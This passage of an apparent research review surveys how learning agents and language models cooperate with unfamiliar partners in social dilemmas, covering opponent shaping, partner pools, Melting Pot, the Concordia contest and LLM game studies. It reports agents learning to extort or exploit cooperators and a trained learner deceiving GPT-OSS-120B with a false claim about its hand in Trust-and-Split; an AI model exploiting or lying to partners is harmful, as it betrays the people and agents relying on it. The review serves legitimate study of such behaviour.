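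Shaping can still help during training, because it can produce a policy that also works against partners that have stopped learning. Two studies from 2024 tested this in 50-step games of Coins on a 3-by-3 board.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a "detective", a network that tries to find the best response to it. Before each move, the detective simulates short continuations of the game to see how the agent would react. The agent learns to play so that the detective's best response also benefits the agent. Training also includes self-play, because agents trained without it learned to extort and did not cooperate with copies of themselves.

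*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the partner is more likely to choose actions with higher Q values. The agent can then influence the partner by changing what the partner's actions earn. The table shows average rewards for both methods and for POLA, an improved version of LOLA.

| Strategy | With a copy of itself | With a pure defector |
|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 0.34 | −0.31 |
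| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |

All three methods protected their agents from most of the loss a pure cooperator would suffer. Best Response Shaping cooperated best with itself but lost the most to a defector. Both studies also tested their agents with a pure cooperator but report those rewards only in charts. Two pure cooperators average about 0.34 each, so a reward well above that would mean the agent was exploiting its partner.

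A partner that searched ahead for its most profitable moves cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents, but it gained by sometimes defecting against POLA agents. The full cooperation is a good sign for a single play, since the partner only had to plan, not learn. The LOQA paper acknowledges that its method cannot shape a partner that does not choose its actions by their value, such as a pure defector that always heads for the nearest coin.

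### Choosing the pool

Random five-number partners are easy to generate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a partner that acts randomly in Coins mostly wanders aimlessly. Designers of agents for larger games therefore usually take partners from training itself. A method called ranked policy memory (RPM) saves copies of the agents at different stages, sorts them by how much reward they earned, and uses them as later partners. The pool then contains both clumsy and skilled players, but if training has only ever produced defectors, it may contain no conditional cooperators.

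*Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains an extra set of policies to act as partners, to try to go beyond past behaviour. The training alternates between two phases. In the first, these policies imitate the learning agents. In the second, they change to make their action probabilities as different as possible from the agents'.

Feng and colleagues compared this method with five others on games from Melting Pot, using partners the agents had not met in training. They rescaled the rewards in each test so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. MAPPO, in the table below, is a standard algorithm that trains agents only with each other's current policies.

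| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma, five tests | Coins, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional distillation | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| RPM | 0.56 to 1.00 | 0.09 to 0.88 |
| MAPPO | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

A varied pool did not always help. MAPPO beat RPM in two of the five Prisoner's Dilemma tests and in four of the five Coins tests. The scores are relative to the other methods, so even a score of 1 does not mean that the agents cooperated. Feng and colleagues checked that both phases of their method were necessary, but in a coordination game, where nobody gains by defecting.

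### Pools for coordination games

Much of the recent work on varied partners concerns games where all players receive the same reward, so the main difficulty is coordination.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four agents start in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid and have to reach four different goals. They can divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways, and self-play usually settles on one. To create varied partners, Kang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a partner enters certain states. Each choice of penalised states leads to a different way of completing the task. The main agent then trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without being told which states are penalised.

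Kang and colleagues found that every method scored between about 940 and 990 when agents from one training run played together. When they combined agents from separate runs, state blocking still scored 957, but the other methods fell to between 77 and 236.

Training can vary the surroundings as well as the partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does both. The researchers first trained a group of partners on many different layouts, then trained a new agent with those partners on many layouts. The new agent also learned to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner's moves. In a game where two players must meet at the same goal, an agent that had trained on varied layouts but only with itself earned about half as much as the new agent when both were tested with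 new partners in new layouts. The researchers also had 73 people play the cooking game Overcooked with six kinds of agent. The new agent earned the most with people, who rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

Sriraman and colleagues address partners that can also adapt. An agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow whatever its partner does, even if the partner could have switched to something better for both. ConventionPlay therefore trains the agent with some partners that know only one convention, meaning one way of coordinating, and others that can adapt to several conventions but not all. To do well with both kinds, the agent has to try the more valuable conventions first and give way if its partner does not follow.

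In one 20-round test game, the players have to choose matching actions, some of which pay more than others. With an inflexible partner, the ConventionPlay agent tried other actions for three to six rounds before adapting, while most other methods adapted within one to three. Across three games in which some conventions paid more than others, ConventionPlay earned 10 to 50 percent more with adaptive partners and up to 5 percent less with inflexible ones.

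These results may not carry over to social dilemmas. In the matching game, an agent whose test fails loses the reward from a few rounds, and its partner has no reason to punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects to test its partner can end cooperation for the rest of the play. Following the partner's lead is safe when both players receive the same reward, but an agent that follows an extortioner's lead ends up cooperating on unfair terms.

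The partners in the pool also have to differ in how they respond to defection. Penalising squares in Coins could produce partners that take different routes to their own coins, but it would not by itself produce partners that retaliate after a theft. More variety also may not make the agent more cooperative. When rewards are shared, any improvement in the agent's response to a partner benefits them both, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pure cooperator added to the pool makes it more profitable for the agent to test its partners and exploit those that do not retaliate.

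## Testing with partners the agent has never met

An agent that does well with its training pool may have learned to cope with strangers, or only with the members of that pool. Testers can tell the difference only by using partners that took no part in the training. A thorough test has four steps:

1. The tester sets some partners aside, and the designer uses them neither to train the agent nor to choose its settings.
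2. The agent plays many games with each type of partner, with no memory of earlier games, and the tester reports the average for each type separately.
3. The tester weights these averages by different partner mixes to see which mixes would change the ranking of the agents.
4. A new learner trains against the finished agent to look for weaknesses that none of the held-out partners happened to exploit.

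### Coins with different partner mixes

The SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC scores for Coins summarize Lerer and Peysakhovich's larger table of average rewards for every pairing over 1,000 games. Each row below shows one agent's average reward against four kinds of partner.

| Agent | Pure cooperator | Pure defector | amTFT | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish policy | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
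| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |

If the first three types of partner are equally common, the selfish policy averages 47.7 points, amTFT 39.3 and the cooperative policy 25.7. The selfish policy's lead comes entirely from the 109 points it earns against pure cooperators, and publishing only the averages would hide this.

Let c, d and t be the shares of pure cooperators, pure defectors and amTFT players. Compared with the selfish policy, amTFT earns 40 points less against a pure cooperator, 16 less against a defector and 31 more against another amTFT player. It therefore has the higher average only if

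31t > 40c + 16d

The next table applies this to three mixes. In the last one, 62 percent are conditional cooperators, the share found in the human experiments described earlier, and everyone else is assumed to defect.

| Shares (c, d, t) | Selfish policy | amTFT | Cooperative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 47.7 | 39.3 | 25.7 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 38.4 | 41.1 | 29.3 |
| 0, 0.38, 0.62 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 19.0 |

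A single average hides an assumption about the mix of partner types. Readers who expect a different mix can recalculate the average only if they have separate results for each type.

Even a single result for "conditional cooperators" can hide important differences among them. AmTFT and grim trigger are both conditional cooperators, but amTFT earns 63 points with another amTFT player and loses 14 with a grim-trigger player, because grim trigger treats harmless steps as defections. If a share g of partners play grim trigger, amTFT beats the selfish policy only when 31t > 40c + 16d + 17g. In the second mix, where half the partners play amTFT, switching 6% of all partners from amTFT to grim trigger is enough to put the selfish policy ahead.

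The full table for Pong is less favourable to amTFT, with a condition of about 2t > 13c + 4d. Even with no pure cooperators, amTFT players would have to outnumber defectors by two to one. The table also does not match the summary scores that Lerer and Peysakhovich report for Pong. It implies a Safety score of about −4 for amTFT instead of −1, and an IncentC score of about 0 instead of 2.5, which would mean that a partner gains nothing by cooperating. Rounding cannot explain these gaps. Their later retest gave a Safety score of −5.2, which is closer to the table, and an IncentC score of 2.6, which is closer to the summary.

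### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, turned the first two steps into a standard test that other researchers can use. It has four parts:

- the substrate, which is the game world without its players;
- the focal population, which is the group of agents under test;
- the background population, which is a group of held-out partners, called bots;
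- the scenario, which is a substrate combined with a particular background population.

Designers may train on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but they may not train with the bots. The score is the average reward of the focal players, excluding the bots' rewards. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with 2 to 16 players in a game.

To make a bot, Leibo and colleagues usually train an agent with a special reward for the behaviour they want, such as collecting a certain item. For more complicated behaviour, they train a network to pursue several goals and write a short script that chooses between them. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, for example, one of these bots cleans only if other players are cleaning. They watch each bot in 10 to 30 games and reject it if it does not behave as intended.

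Scenarios also differ in whether the bots outnumber the focal agents (visitor mode) or are outnumbered by them (resident mode). A further test, universalization, fills every place with copies of one agent, much like SelfMatch. Visitor mode is closest to meeting a stranger, because in resident mode the score depends mostly on how the focal agents treat each other.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with eight players

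In the substrate called Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players walk around collecting green items, which stand for cooperation, and red items, which stand for defection. A player starts an encounter by hitting another with a beam. Each player's share of green items is its probability of cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each receives its expected payoff. If an agent with three green items and one red meets a partner with two of each, the agent gets 1.75 points and the partner 2.75. Players cannot see each other's collections, but they can watch what others pick up.

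Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, training each in a selfish version and a prosocial version in which the players share their rewards. The table shows the average reward per focal player for one of them, A3C. The exploiter in the last column is a selfish A3C agent that trained directly on that one scenario, and its reward serves as a rough upper limit.

| Test | Focal agents and bots | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter |
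|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners only | 8 and 0 | 7.1 | 20.0 | – |
| Unconditional cooperators | 1 and 7 | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| Unconditional cooperators | 6 and 2 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Defectors | 6 and 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Bots that seek out cooperators | 4 and 4 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Bots that retaliate after two defections | 1 and 7 | 52.3 | 8.7 | 60.8 |
| Bots that retaliate after one defection | 1 and 7 | 32.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 |

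The prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones when playing with their training partners, but less than the selfish ones in five of the six scenarios with bots. The other two algorithms showed the same pattern. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate during training, so defectors can exploit them.

The selfish agent's success against bots that retaliate is more surprising. Once provoked, these bots defect against everyone and never forgive. But as the visitor, the agent met seven of them, and in the first of the two scenarios each tolerated one defection, so it could exploit several before retaliation spread. Its reward fell from 52.3 to 32.9 when the bots retaliated at once.

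The rules of the game probably helped the selfish agent too. After an encounter, the player with the lower reward lost its items and dropped out for 200 of the 1,000 steps, while the other kept its items and continued playing. When a cooperator met a defector, the cooperator was the one that dropped out. This gave agents more reason to defect than the payoffs alone would, so we can't infer much from the results about how a prosocial agent would do in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

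The exploiter's score is also an unfair target. An exploiter trained only with cooperators learns to defect from the start, which is safe with those partners. An agent that has never met the bots would have to risk retaliation to find out whether defecting is safe, so it cannot match the exploiter in every scenario. *Melting Pot 2.0* makes this point about its own scenarios and recommends cooperating first, even though constant defection would earn more against some partners.

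Across the whole suite, prosocial agents also did worse on average than selfish ones. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to earn clearly more than an agent that acts at random. Leibo and colleagues also measured what the bots earned, which was usually more when the visitors were prosocial. A developer who cares about the people an agent will deal with would need this second measure, because an agent can raise its main score by exploiting its partners.

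### The second version

The 2022 version of Melting Pot has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It includes a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, where a focal agent has more than 50 encounters with a single bot. Besides cooperators, defectors and two kinds of grim trigger, the possible partners include:

- a tit-for-tat player, with or without occasional mistakes;
- a player who cooperates for a while and then switches to defection;
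- a player who defects until the agent punishes it, then plays tit-for-tat.

The last of these shows why an agent should not always give up on a partner who starts by defecting. Tit-for-tat would get this partner to cooperate, but an agent that defected forever after the first defection would never learn that the partner could be persuaded to cooperate.

In this version, prosocial agents did best in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, reversing the earlier result. It is hard to say why, because the payoff for exploiting a cooperator had risen from 4 to 5, both players now dropped out for the same time after an encounter, and the bots were new. The ranking of the three algorithms also changed, with A3C, renamed ACB and slightly improved, moving from last to first. These reversals suggest that small differences between agents in such tests should carry little weight, especially since the 2021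 results rest on only one training run for each algorithm and substrate, compared with three in the second version.

Coins was also part of the second version. None of the algorithms learned to cooperate in it, but their published scores look good because of how they were scaled. *Melting Pot 2.0* rescales rewards so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Coins, the agent that acted at random had a large negative reward, which pushed all the others towards the top of the scale. Suppose the random agent earns −300, the exploiter 100 and a trained agent 0. The trained agent then scores 300/400, or 0.75, although a reward of 0 is about what two defectors earn. The 2025 Melting Pot scores for bidirectional distillation, given earlier, are relative in the same way.

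### Training a learner against the finished agent

Held-out partners play their own strategies and may miss a weakness in the agent, so a tester can also train a new learner against the agent to search for one. The learner's score then has to be compared with what a cooperative partner would get. Against amTFT in Coins, a pure cooperator gets 65 points and a pure defector 32, so a learner that scored well above 65 after training would have found a way to exploit amTFT. The learner that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained did not find one.

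If the learner finds no weakness, the agent may be robust, or the learner may not have been good enough to find one. Melting Pot has an example of the second case. In King of the Hill, a contest between two teams, Leibo and colleagues trained an exploiter against one team of bots for up to a billion steps. It averaged −990, no better than random play. Agents trained with V-MPO, the best algorithm in the 2021 tests, averaged −3 against the same bots without having met them before. Leibo and colleagues think the bots were too strong for a beginner to learn from, whereas agents in self-play face opponents that improve along with them. But the exploiter learned with A3C, and self-play agents trained with A3C averaged −970, so the algorithm probably mattered too.

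In five scenarios of a two-player rock-paper-scissors game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, an exploiter trained with ACB did no better than random, but one trained with another algorithm did well. A tester should therefore try several algorithms and start some learners from competent policies.

A learner that succeeds against the agent shows how much the agent could lose to someone who had practised against a copy of it, but not what a typical stranger would do.

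### Held-out partners from the same training method

Partners can be new to an agent and still resemble the ones it trained with. In the Coins table, all four partners come from the same two kinds of self-play as the agents under test, so cooperation means the same behavior for all of them. Most of the bots in Melting Pot were trained with A3C or ACB, which are also among the algorithms under test.

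Test results can depend heavily on the algorithm used to train an agent's partners. For the game King of the Hill, Leibo and colleagues trained two teams of bots with the same special reward but different algorithms, A3C and V-MPO. Agents trained with V-MPO averaged 628 points against the A3C team and −156 against the V-MPO team. The game is purely competitive, so the gap may mostly reflect the opponents' skill. But a tester who had used only the A3C team would have greatly overestimated the agents.

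A tester can detect this problem by pairing an agent with partners from its own training run, from other runs of the same method, and from a different method, then comparing the results. A sharp drop from one group to the next shows that the agent relies on shared habits. In the four-goal game described earlier, most methods showed such a drop even when the partners came from other runs of the same method.

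### A fixed last step

Every game in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix ended after exactly 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues point out that the best strategy against the retaliating bots was therefore probably to cooperate until near the end, then defect when the bots had no time left to respond. An agent that learned this strategy would score highly, but the strategy works only if the agent knows when the game will end.

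A total score does not show when the agent earned its points, so the tester has to look at how often the agent defects at each stage of the game. If defection jumps shortly before step 1,000, and the jump disappears when games end at random times, the agent has learned to time its defection by the step count.

The second version of Melting Pot makes it harder for agents to learn to defect just before the game ends. After step 1,000, the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after every further 100 steps. At any point in this phase, an agent can expect about 900 to 1,000 more steps, so its partner will usually have time to retaliate. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents could not learn to defect just before the end because their training games also ended at random.

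### Guesses about who the strangers will be

The choice of partners in a test can determine the result. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, the only conditional cooperators were bots that never cooperate again once they start retaliating, so an agent gained nothing from being able to restore cooperation after a mistake.

The number of scenarios for each type of partner also matters, because averaging over scenarios gives each one equal weight. *Melting Pot 2.0* has seven scenarios for Coins. Four have partners that retaliate, one has a cooperator, one has a defector, and one has either a cooperator or a defector. If the last is equally likely to be either, the shares are c = 0.21, d = 0.21 and t = 0.57. With the payoffs from Lerer and Peysakhovich's table, amTFT would then beat the selfish policy by 5.7 points. With only two scenarios with retaliating partners, the selfish policy would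 win by 4.4 points. Both margins assume that the retaliating partners play like amTFT, which is only roughly right. A tester can leave out one type at a time to see whether the ranking changes.

Designers can also misjudge the partners they build. One of the retaliating bots in Coins punishes an agent that takes three of its coins within 150 steps. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, an agent does best against this bot by taking only coins of its own colour. But under that rule, an agent could take two of the bot's coins every 150 steps unpunished, and would gain up to 2 points each time if it missed none of its own coins by doing so. The tester would see the agent earn more than it would under full cooperation, and the bot earn less.

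Tournaments like Axelrod's depend less on one designer's guesses, because each program plays against strategies that other people wrote. But entrants may design their programs for the opponents they expect in a tournament, as Li did.

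## Language-model agents with unknown partners

The agents described so far practised the same game they were later tested on. A large language model has usually never played the game it is tested on. It is a neural network trained on a huge body of writing to predict text, and then on general tasks such as answering questions. At test time it receives a text prompt that gives the rules and the moves so far, and it replies with its next move.

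The model may still have learned a lot about the game in training, because many books and web pages discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it can adapt only in context, like the small networks trained on mixed pools.

The partner may also talk, so an agent can learn something about it without the risk of defecting to test it. In the supplier negotiation, the purchasing agent could ask about the supplier's costs, though the sales agent could lie.

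### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference that applied Melting Pot's approach to agents that act in plain language. It had five kinds of scenario:

- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
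- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers choose each day between striking for higher pay and earning their wages.
- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers.
- **Reality Show:** contestants talk, then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

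A program called the Game Master describes the situation to each agent in words. The agent replies with an action to attempt, and the Game Master determines the result. Each character has its own memories and personality, which the entrants could not know in advance.

Every entrant had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared only the code that entrants wrote around it. This code controls what the agent remembers and what prompts it sends to the model. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

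The entrants had two months to try out their agents on published scenarios. The organisers then evaluated the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new times, places and partners. The partners followed common human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. As in Melting Pot, the agent under test was sometimes a lone visitor and sometimes in the majority. Most scenarios rewarded an agent only if it found an outcome that benefited both sides, but a few tested whether it could protect itself from uncooperative partners.

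Smith and colleagues scaled each score so that 0 was the lowest result theoretically possible in the scenario and 1 the highest. This avoids the problem with Coins in *Melting Pot 2.0*, where one agent did so badly that all the others looked good by comparison. The average score was 0.426 overall, but it varied widely between scenarios and approached 0.9 in one.

The agents were ranked by Elo rating, a system from chess that rates players by their wins and losses against each other. The five best agents then played a second round together with a simple baseline called the rational agent. The two rounds had different groups of players, so only the order within each column of the table is meaningful.

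| Agent | Elo with held-out partners | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The leader finished the first round 111 Elo points ahead of the baseline, which by the usual formula means it would win about 65 percent of their comparisons. But it came last in the final, behind the baseline. Three voting methods had also ranked it first or joint first in the first round, so the change of partners probably explains its fall better than the ranking method does.

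The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In a statistical model of each agent's abilities, the best agents appeared to differ from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst appeared weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues therefore identify persuasion and norm enforcement as the main gaps.

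The small number of scenario types makes it hard to isolate individual skills. Persuasion is listed as a skill for every type except Haggling, so its apparent effect may partly reflect that haggling was easier. Several entrants reported much higher scores during development, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the published scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless replies, so some failures may have had little to do with cooperation.

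### Language models against fixed partners

In a story with several characters, it is hard to tell what an agent is responding to. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test of five older models. They played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 8 points, mutual defection 5, exploiting a cooperator 10 and being exploited 0. The table shows the total each model earned with three fixed partners.

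| Model | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45 | 80 | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 40 | 98 | 88 |
| text-davinci-003 | 20 | 98 | 74 |
| Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Best possible | 50 | 100 | 95 |

Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated whatever the partner did. GPT-4 played like grim trigger and never cooperated again after the partner's single defection. It scored 90 points because this partner never retaliated. Against a tit-for-tat player who defected by mistake in round 1, the same play would have scored 50 points, compared with 72 for cooperating throughout.

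*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models with partners that played fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperating and always defecting. The prompt stated the number of rounds, usually ten. The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated, averaged over several social dilemmas and all partners.

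| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both reciprocated, but Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round, like the selfish partner in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

The Gemini 3 models rarely cooperate after a defection, which is consistent with both grim trigger, Affonso's interpretation, and tit-for-tat, because neither strategy cooperates straight after a defection. Evidence that the models cooperate again once their partner does would point to tit-for-tat. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are also imprecise, because those models played each combination of game and partner only once.

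Cooperation differed greatly between versions, falling from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. If a supplier updates the model behind its sales agent, what a buyer has learned about that agent may no longer apply.

Results for the same model can also differ sharply between studies. Affonso found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14 percent of the time after cooperation and 22 percent after defection. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however much history the prompt included. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25 percent when it saw 80. A longer record gives a model more evidence about its partner but can also change the model's behaviour in unwanted ways.

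Models may also fail to take into account whether they will meet a partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared small open models with people. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing partners. Most of the models either cooperated a lot in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed.

### Responding to partners in a group

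*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models, one from each of five developers, that a company might plausibly use for large numbers of agents. In the game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they can give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a probability that the players know.

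In 1,000 of the games, one model played with five scripted partners. The model should contribute nothing if the partners always contribute 4, because they reach the target by themselves in six rounds, or if they always contribute 0, because the target is then out of reach. The table shows how many units the models contributed before and after earlier rounds had settled the outcome.

| Model | Partners give 4: before | Partners give 4: after | Partners give 0: before | Partners give 0: after |
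|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Early contributions can be reasonable because the model doesn't yet know its partners, but once the outcome is settled, further contributions are wasted whatever the model believes about its partners. The first three models had almost completely stopped contributing by that point, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 continued. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of these wasted contributions may be due to poor arithmetic.

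The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response was to contribute an equal share of the target. Qwen3-235B was also a risky partner because it usually contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, even when the group needed its contribution. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but groups of five Flash-Lite players and one Qwen3-235B player did so in only 11 of 30 games.

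### Training language models for social dilemmas

Further training on social dilemmas can make language models more selfish. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models by self-play, using a standard method that makes a move more likely if it led to a higher reward than comparable games did. All of them ended up playing selfishly, even those that had cooperated at first.

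They then adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, to language models. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than the player could have expected. Standard training strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, the sum covers all earlier moves k, γ gives less weight to distant moves, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose a move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for the partner, with β and γ both 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 1, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, so training encourages the move. If they add up to −1, the result is −1 − 2 = −3, so training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help a partner only when earlier play has gone well for the agent.

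Piche and colleagues used this method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the others involved dividing items that the players valued differently:

- **Split No-Comm:** both players know the values, and each proposes a division without talking.
- **Trust-and-Split:** the players divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making their proposals.

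In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with cooperators, and lost little more than the first round to defectors. For the other games, the average rewards give the following SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC scores.

| Game and agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm: Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | −0.5 | 16.2 |
| Split No-Comm: pure defector | 82.5 | 0 | −14.2 |
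| Trust-and-Split: Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |
| Trust-and-Split: trained cooperator | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Trust-and-Split: trained defector | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave their partners a reason to cooperate and lost little to defectors. They also exploited pure cooperators somewhat, earning 134 points in Split No-Comm while the cooperator earned 103.

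Piche and colleagues then trained a selfish learner against a frozen copy of the agent, and it learned to cooperate. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the learner learned to exploit it in Trust-and-Split. The learner sometimes falsely claimed that its scissors beat GPT-OSS-120B's rock, so it should get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

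The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in selfish play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. The researchers also paired trained agents only with agents from the same run.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* instead trains an agent to steer how its partner learns. The agent, built on the small model Gemma 2 2B, plays five 20-round games in a row with a partner whose weights change after each game. The prompt gives the agent a count of all outcomes so far, which it can use to learn to steer the partner. It learned to exploit partners that initially cooperated 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. When the researchers raised the agent's own reward for mutual cooperation, it led the partner to cooperate instead. If the game is played only once, however, there are no updates between games for the agent to steer.

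Another approach needs no training on the game. In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) use one language model to predict the partner's next move from examples of its earlier moves, and another to predict the next state and reward. The agent simulates many continuations and picks the action with the highest average reward. In Overcooked, it generally did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on varied partners. More simulation improved its results.

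Overcooked gives both players the same reward, so the method has not yet been tested with a partner who has a reason to exploit the agent. In a social dilemma, an agent that had always cooperated would have no examples of how its partner responds to defection. The model would have to predict that response from text about such games in its training data.

### Inference or recall

A model that plays well with a stranger may have worked out what kind of partner it has, or it may be following a rule it knows from its training text. Good results against cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players fit both explanations, because a model can do well against all three by playing tit-for-tat, without identifying its partner's type.

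Researchers often test models by renaming the game. Akata and colleagues replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with pairs of letters, changed points to dollars or coins, and put the game into different stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version, which shows that its behaviour does not depend on particular words. However, a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. Affonso also used random letters, yet the sample replies in his paper mention cooperating, defecting and a "dominant strategy".

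Changing the incentives is a stronger test because it makes a memorised answer wrong. Huynh and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe to zero, which made contributing pointless. Four of the five models still contributed about as much as before, even when the researchers removed the game's name and the moral language from the prompt. But when the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20.0 to 1.4. Those two models could evidently respond to the absence of risk, but by default they contributed an equal share. This looks more like a general habit of contributing one's share than recall of one famous game.

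Researchers can also compare what a model predicts with what it does. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a coordination game with a partner who alternated between two options. GPT-4 predicted the pattern correctly from round 5 but kept choosing its preferred option. It began to alternate only when they asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Similarly, several of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested could identify which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet hardly changed their contributions.

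Piche and colleagues invented Trust-and-Split for their study and disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma by removing its name and calling the moves A and B, which left models less to recall. An untrained model told to reciprocate played much like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not cooperate reliably in either of the games about dividing items. In those games it had to work out for itself which proposals counted as cooperation, and the instruction to reciprocate was not enough. The trained agents did better, but they had practised these games, so their success is not evidence that a model can infer a stranger's type in an unfamiliar game.

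The evidence so far fits simple rules and habits better than careful inference about the partner. The models did respond to their partners: in the scripted games with fixed contributions, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in what four of the five models contributed. But they rarely chose the best response. Recalled knowledge can still help in a single play, as a prior over how strangers behave. It hurts performance when the partner follows a pattern that the training text does not cover, or when a familiar rule is wrong for the game.
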